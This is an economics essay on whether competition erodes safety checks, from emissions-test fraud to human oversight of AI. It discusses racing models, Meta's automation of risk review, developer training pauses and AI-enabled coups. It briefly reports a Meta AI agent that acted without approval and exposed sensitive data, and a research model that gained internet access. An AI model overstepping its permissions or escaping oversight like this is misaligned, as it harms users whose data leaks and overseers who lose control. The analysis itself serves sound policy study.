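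Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations at the 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles. These stations, run by organizations such as police departments and utilities, had no customers to lose. This is evidence against the possibility that mechanics in areas with many stations just learn tricks from their neighbors.

The details of the test suggest how stations cheated. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after substantial driving. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The stricter rule seems to have kept competition from weakening the test, although newer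 cars also fail less often, so stations have less to gain by cheating on them.

New stations responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. Competition had no detectable effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely than other drivers to switch stations when competitors are nearby.

A monopoly would not eliminate fraud in these tests. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail, so adding or removing one competitor changes the total only slightly. However, a station with no competitor within 0.2 miles may have several within a mile, so the comparison probably understates the effect of having no competitors at all.

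### Inspectors who need customers

Bond-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. The higher ratings gave investors less accurate information.

In an earlier study of liver transplants, Jason Snyder, one of Bennett's coauthors, found that competing centers exaggerated how ill their patients were by unnecessarily admitting them to intensive care to move them up the waiting list. This had little effect on patients' health overall, because rival centers' exaggerations largely canceled out.

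Competition tends to give customers more of what they want, which is not always safety. Patients want to survive, and English hospitals with more rivals had fewer deaths from heart attacks. But drivers want to pass their emissions tests and bond issuers want high ratings, so emissions testers and rating agencies become less strict when they have more rivals, unless someone other than the party under inspection chooses and pays them. Some American states run their own emissions stations, which removes the competition for customers but gives drivers fewer places to get tested.

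### Airline profits and accidents

Airline passengers want safety but can't inspect an engine or a training program. The economist Ian Savage notes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. He concludes that market failures leave the main airlines offering much the same level of safety.

An airline loses customers and aircraft in a crash, so it has reason to prevent one, but it may still cut maintenance when money is short. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. Her controls included flight length and experience.

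In Rose's sample of airlines, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect better managers at some airlines. It seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear link among the largest.

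Later studies disagree. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines in a sample of 110 airlines from 26 countries. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* reports the same for 372 airlines in 70 countries, over a period that includes most of the same years. But Peter Madsen found that 133 US airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). An airline close to its profit target may be the most tempted to cut safety spending to reach it.

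*Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) uses quarterly records of 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. In standard models, more profitable airlines had more accidents. In a model that allowed for the large number of quarters without accidents, profitable airlines were more likely to avoid accidents but tended to have more otherwise. The average airline had only about one accident every ten quarters, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model. Low profits may well have made small airlines less safe, but the evidence is much weaker for large modern ones.

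None of these studies measures competition, but Rose checked whether accidents became more likely after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, and found no sign that they had. Improving technology could have hidden a small increase. The Federal Aviation Administration also kept setting safety standards for every airline, so rivals could not legally undercut each other by ignoring them. *Flying safe*, a study of airlines in seventy countries by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, found fewer accidents where laws were stricter and enforcement was stronger.

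### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Employers bear part of the cost of workplace injuries through lost production, more expensive insurance and the extra wages that dangerous work requires. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, estimated that each injury lowers a firm's value by about $99,000. Preventing injuries can therefore be profitable, but a firm has to pay for training and repairs now, while the benefits come only gradually.

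One study matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, a typical difference between companies, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

Debt might rise for reasons that also make work more dangerous, such as rapid growth. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had:

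- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt companies that had to repay or replace a lot of debt at that moment.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, changing how much oil companies could spend on their businesses outside oil.

In all three tests, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. The estimates imply that a large increase in cash flow, equal to about 15 percent of assets, lowers injuries by 8 to 12 percent. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and in the credit-freeze test, injuries were already following different trends in the two groups before the freeze. But all three tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by coincidence.

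Debt is one of the pressures that economists recommend for removing slack, but it may also reduce spending on safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studied companies that had broken the conditions of a loan, which gives lenders more influence over a company's spending, and found that pressure from creditors made workplaces more dangerous.

However, injuries sometimes rise with profits. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines, whose profits depend on world prices. When metal prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. When mines received extra cash without a change in the value of their output, injuries fell.

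Charles and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of lost production. Stopping a mine for a safety check, like interrupting production to switch to new technology, costs more when each ton earns a high margin. A firm with market power may therefore easily afford inspectors but still be reluctant to let them stop production, unless its customers will wait for delivery.

### Tariff cuts and social responsibility

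Competition from imports seems to have made some companies treat their workers and customers better. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs, which lowered the average tariff from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. She matched 254 manufacturers in the affected industries with 254 similar ones in other industries, and compared how their social ratings changed over the three years after the cuts.

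The ratings came from KLD, an investment adviser that listed each company's strengths in areas such as employee benefits, product quality and the environment. The average company started with 1.75 strengths. Companies that faced a tariff cut gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, an increase of roughly a fifth. Most of the gain was in strengths related to employees and customers, with a small gain for the environment and none for society at large. The effect was more than twice as large at companies selling to consumers as at those selling to other businesses.

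Flammer suggests that American companies could not match foreign rivals on cost, so they tried to win the loyalty of customers and staff. This fits the case where customers can see what they are getting. But she counted the strengths KLD recorded rather than spending, and left out KLD's separate list of concerns, so a company could have scored higher after introducing flexible working hours even if it had also dismissed half its safety inspectors.

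*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, which covers 48 countries from 2002 to 2015, also finds that companies did more corporate social responsibility work when competition intensified, especially where social norms favored it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarizes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. That result is more relevant to prevention, though firms in competitive industries may differ in other ways that affect safety.

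Tariff cuts can even help outsiders. ECGI's *When market frictions reduce carbon performance improves* describes a study by Manuel Kathan and three coauthors of US companies' carbon emissions. After large tariff cuts, emissions from companies' own production fell by 20 to 25 percent relative to revenue, and total emissions did not rise. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to more efficient production. A company that burns less fuel helps outsiders while lowering its own costs, but one that saves money by dismissing an inspector leaves outsiders worse off.

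### Rivals, shortage of money and common rules

The emissions and tariff studies measure competition, whereas the airline and injury studies mostly measure profit, debt or cash. A firm can face competition without being short of cash, or be short of cash without facing competition. A company with no serious rivals may lack cash because its owners have loaded it with debt, as happened at some of the nursing homes that private equity funds bought. At New York's emissions stations, strict testing risked driving customers away, so extra cash alone would not have removed the temptation to cheat.

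Profits also affect how well liability works. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does 1 billion of harm, and could prevent it for 2 million a year. Prevention would avert an average of 10 million of harm a year. If the firm is worth only 100 million, its owners can't lose more than that, even if the firm is legally liable for all the harm. Their expected loss is 1 million a year, so they skip prevention. If market power makes the firm worth 2 billion, they stand to lose the full 10 million a year on average and have good reason to pay the 2 million.

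A rule that covers every rival can preserve spending on prevention even where profits are thin. If all firms in the first example have to inspect, the competitive price rises from 80 to 90 and customers pay for the inspection. No firm loses sales to a rival that skips inspection, although some customers may buy less or switch to foreign suppliers the rule doesn't cover.

This works only if firms expect to get caught when they cheat. New York's stations all faced the same testing rules, but in 2010 the state revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109 after audits and complaints. Weak enforcement put stations that obeyed the rules at a disadvantage, because drivers could take their business to a station that cheated.

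## Whether a dominant firm can keep paying for human oversight of AI

Employing people to check an AI system's work costs money, and a rival can choose not to do it. Two papers on AI risk predict that competition will therefore eliminate these reviewers. A firm with market power could keep them, but only if its customers will accept a price high enough to cover the expense and its managers and investors want to spend the money on reviewers. Meta, though very profitable, replaced much of its human review with AI in 2025 and 2026.

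### Why competition might remove reviewers

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision loses some of that speed and has to pay the reviewers. Its investors may also object, because companies can copy AI systems for the price of computing power, and capital flows to businesses that can grow without hiring.

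Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar scenario in evolutionary terms. At first, people check AI output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies remove the checks to save money, and any that keep them lose out to competitors. Only this last step requires competition, so a monopoly's managers could also decide to stop paying reviewers who never seem to find anything.

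Neither paper measures how much business a firm loses by keeping human oversight, but Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety in AI development. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs are much harder to understand. But rule-based programs couldn't do most of what deep learning can, so developers would have had a strong reason to switch even without rivals.

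Hendrycks also imagines the opposite outcome, in which a careful lab called OpenMind is the first to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough that others have little reason to develop their own. OpenMind dominates AI as Google dominates search, and its trustworthy researchers shape most AI systems. He considers this highly improbable because he expects many organizations to adapt many different systems to their own purposes.

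A less ambitious version needs only ordinary market power, in whatever business uses the AI. It rests on four premises:

- Dominant firms earn rents.
- The rents last.
- Managers choose to spend some of them on oversight.
- Investors allow it.

The argument fails for a firm if any of the four premises is false for it. If each premise independently had a 70 percent chance of being true for a given firm, all four would be true for about one firm in four.

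### How much oversight a firm can afford

Suppose an entrant that uses no human oversight can make the product for e per unit. Customers would pay s more to stay with the incumbent, perhaps because they trust it or find switching a nuisance. The incumbent can then charge up to e + s. If its unit cost is c before oversight and oversight adds h, it avoids a loss as long as c + h is no more than e + s. The most it can spend on oversight is therefore given by

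h ≤ s + (e − c).

With s = 12, e = 85 and c = 80, the incumbent can charge up to 97, which is 17 above its cost. It can therefore pay 10 for oversight and still make a profit of 7.

AI could change both firms' costs and the extra amount customers would pay to avoid switching. Suppose the entrant builds its business around AI and gets its cost down to 74, while the incumbent is slower to reorganize and reaches 76. Customers now have software that compares offers and moves their data, so they would pay only 8 more to stay with the incumbent. The incumbent can then charge at most 82, which is 6 above its cost. Oversight costing 10 per unit now causes a loss of 4 per unit, even though the incumbent has become more efficient.

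The cost of oversight, h, should also include the cost of delay. If waiting for approval costs the firm another 8 per unit in lost sales, h rises to 18, which is more than the firm can afford even in the first market.

Other avoidable costs also reduce what a firm can spend on oversight. If slack raised the incumbent's cost in the first market from 80 to 88, it would have only 9 to spare and could no longer afford its reviewers. It could keep them by cutting the slack, but its managers may find it easier to dismiss reviewers than to fight a union.

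The first premise, that dominant firms earn rents, is true of some firms but probably not most, since the rise in American markups was concentrated in a minority of firms. Even a high markup doesn't ensure that a firm can keep paying for oversight, because that depends on the costs of an entrant that may not exist yet.

The second premise, that the firm's rents will last, is harder to judge. The Great Lakes iron mines kept their rents for nearly a century, but the cost of shipping ore protected them. A software company relies more on customers' reluctance to switch and on its lead over new competitors, both of which AI could weaken. The duration of past rents may therefore be a poor guide to how long a software company's rents will last.

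### When everything except the reviewers gets cheaper

Suppose AI lowers a firm's other costs from 80 to 20 per unit, while human oversight still costs 10. Oversight then rises from 11 percent of total cost (10 out of 90) to 33 percent (10 out of 30). Anyone looking for savings will notice it sooner, even though it costs no more than before.

Oversight doesn't become unaffordable just because its share grows. A firm that still has 17 to spare can pay 10 for reviewers. But competition would probably reduce prices along with costs. If s, e and c all fall to a quarter of their original values, the firm has only 4.25 to spare and can't pay for the same reviewers. William Baumol described a similar problem in the performing arts, where a string quartet still needs four musicians while machines make other things cheaper.

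The firm can respond by making reviewers more productive. If AI handles the routine checks and each reviewer covers four times as many units, oversight costs 2.5 per unit and the firm can afford it again. But people then see fewer of the decisions, so the firm has to know how often the automated checks miss something.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two trends that could make human reviewers more expensive. Employers must pay taxes on human workers and follow wage and safety rules for them, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it. Many reviewers develop their judgment by first doing the work they later check, so companies that stop hiring beginners may find experienced reviewers scarce ten years later.

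### Losses the firm would bear and rules its rivals must follow

Oversight can also save a firm money. If it prevents losses that would have cost the firm an average of L per unit, its net cost is h − L, and the condition becomes

h − L ≤ s + (e − c).

In the second market, where the firm has only 6 to spare, it can afford oversight costing 10 if that oversight prevents losses of at least 4. If it prevents losses of 10 or more, it pays for itself, and the firm would keep it even without market power. Harm to other people counts toward these losses only to the extent that the firm has to pay for it.

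A law that also requires the entrant to have oversight raises the entrant's cost. If oversight costs both firms the same, it doesn't change the difference between their costs, so the incumbent can afford oversight whenever it could have survived with neither firm paying for it.

| Market | Highest price | Cost before oversight | Net cost of oversight | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entrant | 97 | 80 | 10 | 7 |
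| Cheaper entrant | 82 | 76 | 10 | −4 |
| Cheaper entrant, but oversight prevents losses of 5 | 82 | 76 | 5 | 1 |
| Cheaper entrant, but the law requires the same oversight of both | 92 | 76 | 10 | 6 |

The law protects the incumbent less if the entrant can comply more cheaply. If oversight costs the entrant only 3, the incumbent can spend 9 on oversight, which is still 1 less than it needs.

Utah has set a schedule for reducing human oversight of an AI prescriber, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical medications to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks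 only a weekly sample.

Regulation explains this case, because the state's approval included both the physician checks and the schedule for relaxing them. The reduction resembles Hendrycks's story, in which people stop checking after a period without problems. If physicians found no serious error in the first 500 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be alarming for drugs that can kill.

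### Whether managers want reviewers

Even if a firm can afford oversight, its managers may not want it. The manager in Williamson's model likes a large staff and might hire reviewers for that reason alone. But reviewers also delay products and tell colleagues that their work isn't good enough, so a manager who wants a quiet life may prefer to do without them. Serious accidents are also rare, so it is hard for her to judge what the reviewers are worth.

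Meta's human risk reviewers used to decide whether new features could be released on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, after checking for problems such as threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false content. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

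Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy said technology could now handle routine processes. Meta could clearly have afforded to keep the jobs, since it had 75,945 employees that June and 100 jobs were about 0.13 percent of its workforce.

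Managers' choice best explains this case, though competition was one of their reasons. Allyn and Bond mention that Meta wanted to move faster against TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, but also that it was loosening its rules on speech. Competition over speed is different from the threat of closure that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Meta's product teams now decide whether to ask for a human review, and they have a reason not to, because Meta judges them partly by how quickly they launch products.

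Regulation affected how much Meta automated. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews, but Meta still automated most of them. According to the documents, Meta's Irish headquarters kept decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, where the law is stricter. The same company, with the same rents, may therefore be keeping more human oversight where the law requires more. The documents don't establish how many people in Ireland do this work.

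### Content moderation at Meta

Content moderators mostly check what users post, so replacing them with AI doesn't in itself reduce oversight of AI. But someone then has to oversee the AI, and the people who hear users' appeals do part of that work.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

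The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year from the rollout. Meta disputes that cost is the reason for it and points to its own tests, in which the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some moderation teams had lost half their staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, adds that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The count may have risen only because more people reported takedowns to the group.

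Both Meta and its employees could be right. Suppose human moderators make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in other languages, while AI makes 70 and 17. The total falls by 13 percent, but mistakes outside English rise by 70 percent.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models replacing Meta's reviewers learned partly from those reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If Meta dismisses too many reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to correct later models with.

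Meta seems to have cut human moderation partly because it needed money for AI. *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, an article on the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда, describes the cuts as part of a wider effort to offset Mark Zuckerberg's enormous spending on AI. Competition plays an indirect role, because Meta is spending so much partly to keep up with other AI developers.

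Meta also considered much deeper cuts. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation of Project OT, under which Meta explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent. Small groups of employees would have supervised AI agents that did the daily work. In May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10 percent of its staff. Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round hours earlier.

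Meta's internal figures suggest why Zuckerberg may have hesitated. The number of code changes had grown 220 percent in a year, but the number of new or updated features reaching users had grown only 36 percent. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40 percent, and the time employees spent fixing such problems rose 70 percent, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026).

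Mann first reported one such incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. An AI agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't allowed to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said no user data was mishandled.

Meta bears much of the cost of such failures, so it has a selfish reason to keep some human control. This cost is the L in the condition, and it may be large for internal AI agents. InternetUA attributes the cancellation to employees' resistance and problems with the technology, but Stan notes that Reuters couldn't establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind.

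Investors could not have forced either the cuts or the cancellation, because Zuckerberg controls the votes. But *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), the Reuters report, says some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending. They may have influenced him, especially since Meta pays employees partly in shares. On the available evidence, he and his senior managers chose the cuts, under some pressure from investors and from the race to build AI.

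### Developers that depend on investors

Leading AI developers may have market power but no current profit to spend. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Investors cover the loss because they hope for rents later, so the fourth premise matters much more for such a company than the first.

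Investors would probably worry more about oversight delaying the next model than about the cost of paying reviewers, since a delay could let a rival take the market they hope to win. If a developer has 40 billion in cash and loses 40 billion a year, spending another 2 billion a year on oversight would shorten the time until it runs out of money from 12 months to about 11.4.

A training pause is a delay of this kind. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then banned live internet access during frontier training and began reviewing each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and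 reward.

OpenAI's managers seem to have chosen to pause, and at least the second time they seem to have been responding to a specific failure. Fear of lawsuits or new rules may also have influenced them. The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition removes oversight, because a company with large losses and close rivals stopped work anyway. But 11 days is about 3 percent of a year, and investors who tolerate that might not tolerate a six-month pause, particularly if other developers kept working.

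In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision in a statement that November. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized the statement.

Competition is the most likely reason Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A developer that pauses alone loses little if its rivals are far behind, but it can lose its lead if they are close. Investors may have pushed in the same direction, since a developer that falls behind will find it harder to raise money, and the two pressures can't be separated in Anthropic's case. The change in Anthropic's promise doesn't prove that the company will oversee its systems less. It can still pause, but without the commitment its managers would have to defend that decision to investors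 when a delay would hurt the company most.

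## Market power as a protection for oversight and as a danger in itself

A developer that pauses while close rivals keep working can lose its lead, so a developer with few rivals should risk less by being cautious. But it also loses few customers if it is careless, and it may have enough influence to weaken the rules it has to follow. People who worry about AI risk therefore disagree about whether concentration in the industry is a protection or a threat.

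### Why fewer competitors might be safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures the enmity between teams.

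Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table gives this probability, and the results when teams know more, for e = 1. At that level of enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

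| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Risk falls as skill becomes more important, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

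Information raises the risk in this model partly because the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) examines races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Teams that discover they are evenly matched still cut corners, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore make a race safer if the outcome depends enough on luck.

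*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the best support for the view that richer competitors can be more cautious. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk of disaster if there are few firms, but increases it if there are many.

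With enough competitors, firms race even though they expect a net loss. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a disaster, whoever caused it, and would gain 20 by winning safely. If it stays out of the race, its rivals have an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster, so it expects to lose 18. If it joins, the risk of disaster rises to 20 percent, but its 40 percent chance of winning safely reduces its expected loss to 12. It therefore joins, although everyone would be better off without the race.

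Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much safety a lab would demand in return for delay. In his model, a lab accepts another month only if this lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. With Gan's values, three labs each require a reduction of 0.083, or roughly 8 percentage points of risk when the hazard is small. If a single rule set the same pace for all three to maximize their joint profit, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

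In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario and fitted the model to it, so the figures are illustrative. When he started from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowered the risk to 3.8 percent.

Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Most of these models still imply that fewer competitors are better, but no one has tested them against data on AI developers.

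### Why concentration is dangerous

A monopoly's customers can't leave if they distrust its oversight, and employees who object have no similar firm to join. Regulators lose the standard of comparison that Farrell saw as the benefit of a second firm.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI that can replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. They were especially concerned that a few people at a leading developer might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, or build secret loyalties into them. Human reviewers can report what they see or refuse to cooperate, so a developer that replaces them removes a check on its own leaders as well as on its AI.

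Competition authorities have found that AI developers are less independent than their number suggests. In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained some consultation and control rights, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch partners. Both authorities described risks to competition, and neither found that anyone had broken the law.

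A dominant firm also has more to gain from lobbying. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry 100 million a year, and getting it would cost 30 million in lobbying. A monopolist would gain 70 million. One of five equal firms would save only 20 million, so it wouldn't pay for the campaign alone, although the five could share the cost through a trade association.

Rivals sometimes oppose each other's lobbying. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability for large-scale harm, and Anthropic opposed it, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026). With only one developer, legislators would not have heard a competitor's objections.

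Firms can also ask for strict rules to keep competitors out. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of this. But a firm may simply want to be careful without losing ground to its rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita noted in UChicago Harris (2026), an article about his model. It is therefore hard to infer a firm's motives from its request for regulation.

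### A monopolist whose managers do not value oversight

Suppose a monopolist has 17 per unit to spare and oversight costs 10, but its managers consider reviewers a nuisance and hire none. No rival can take advantage of their neglect. The racing models leave out this possibility because every team in these models wants to avoid disaster and gives up safety only to win. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, but real managers may neglect oversight even without competition.

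More competition would help if customers bear the harm and can judge the oversight, but not if outsiders bear the harm. In that case, new competitors would have no more reason than the monopolist to hire reviewers, and they would have less money to pay them.

A monopolist can also keep paying reviewers who approve everything. The review department looks fully staffed, and outsiders can't compare its error rate with another firm's. Managers could test the reviewers by planting errors, but they would do so only if they wanted to know whether the reviewers catch them.

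Suppose half of all managers value oversight and every firm can afford it. A monopoly then has a 50 percent chance of neglecting it. With five firms whose managers decide independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one neglects it and the same chance that at least one keeps it. If one careless firm is enough to cause a catastrophe, the monopoly is safer. If harm is proportional to sales, the average harm is the same in both markets, but customers and regulators in the five-firm market will probably have a careful firm to compare the others with.

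Even a monopolist who fears disaster considers only her own losses. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a monopolist keeps advancing her technology as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added risk of disaster. Suppose her firm is worth 100 billion, and another month of development would raise its value by 3 percent but carry a 2 percent risk of destroying it. She gains about 1 billion on average and continues. If the disaster would also cost other people 1 trillion, she imposes an expected loss of 20 billion on them. In this model, two competing firms never stop earlier than she would and may go further, so competition doesn't solve the problem.

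### Rules that bind every firm

A firm with little profit to spare can still keep its reviewers if it has a reason to pay for oversight other than its managers' goodwill. If a law requires oversight at every firm, customers pay for it through higher prices, as they do for safety inspections, so no firm needs market power to afford it.

Such a law can fail if inspectors are weak, as they were at New York's emissions stations, or if foreign rivals are exempt. It can also increase concentration when compliance has a large fixed cost. A cost of 50 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of 50 billion, but half the revenue of a firm with sales of 100 million.

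Firms may also offset a safety rule by moving faster. In Gan's model, when every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule also sets the pace of research, the risk falls to 4 percent.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the non-binding White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A signatory therefore still needs money to spare and managers who want to keep its promises.

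### Liability and insurance

A firm that is liable for the harm it causes doesn't need spare profit per unit to fund oversight, because oversight that prevents enough harm saves the firm at least as much in damages as it costs. Market power still plays a limited role, since liability deters a firm only up to the firm's value, which market power can raise.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which developers race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is, unless they face enough private liability for it. A firm has little reason to let a rival go first if a disaster would hurt both of them regardless of who caused it. Liability gives the firm a reason to hold back because it falls on the developer responsible. Liability fails to do this if victims can't prove what caused the harm, if legislators limit it, as the Illinois bill would, or if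 the disaster leaves no working courts.

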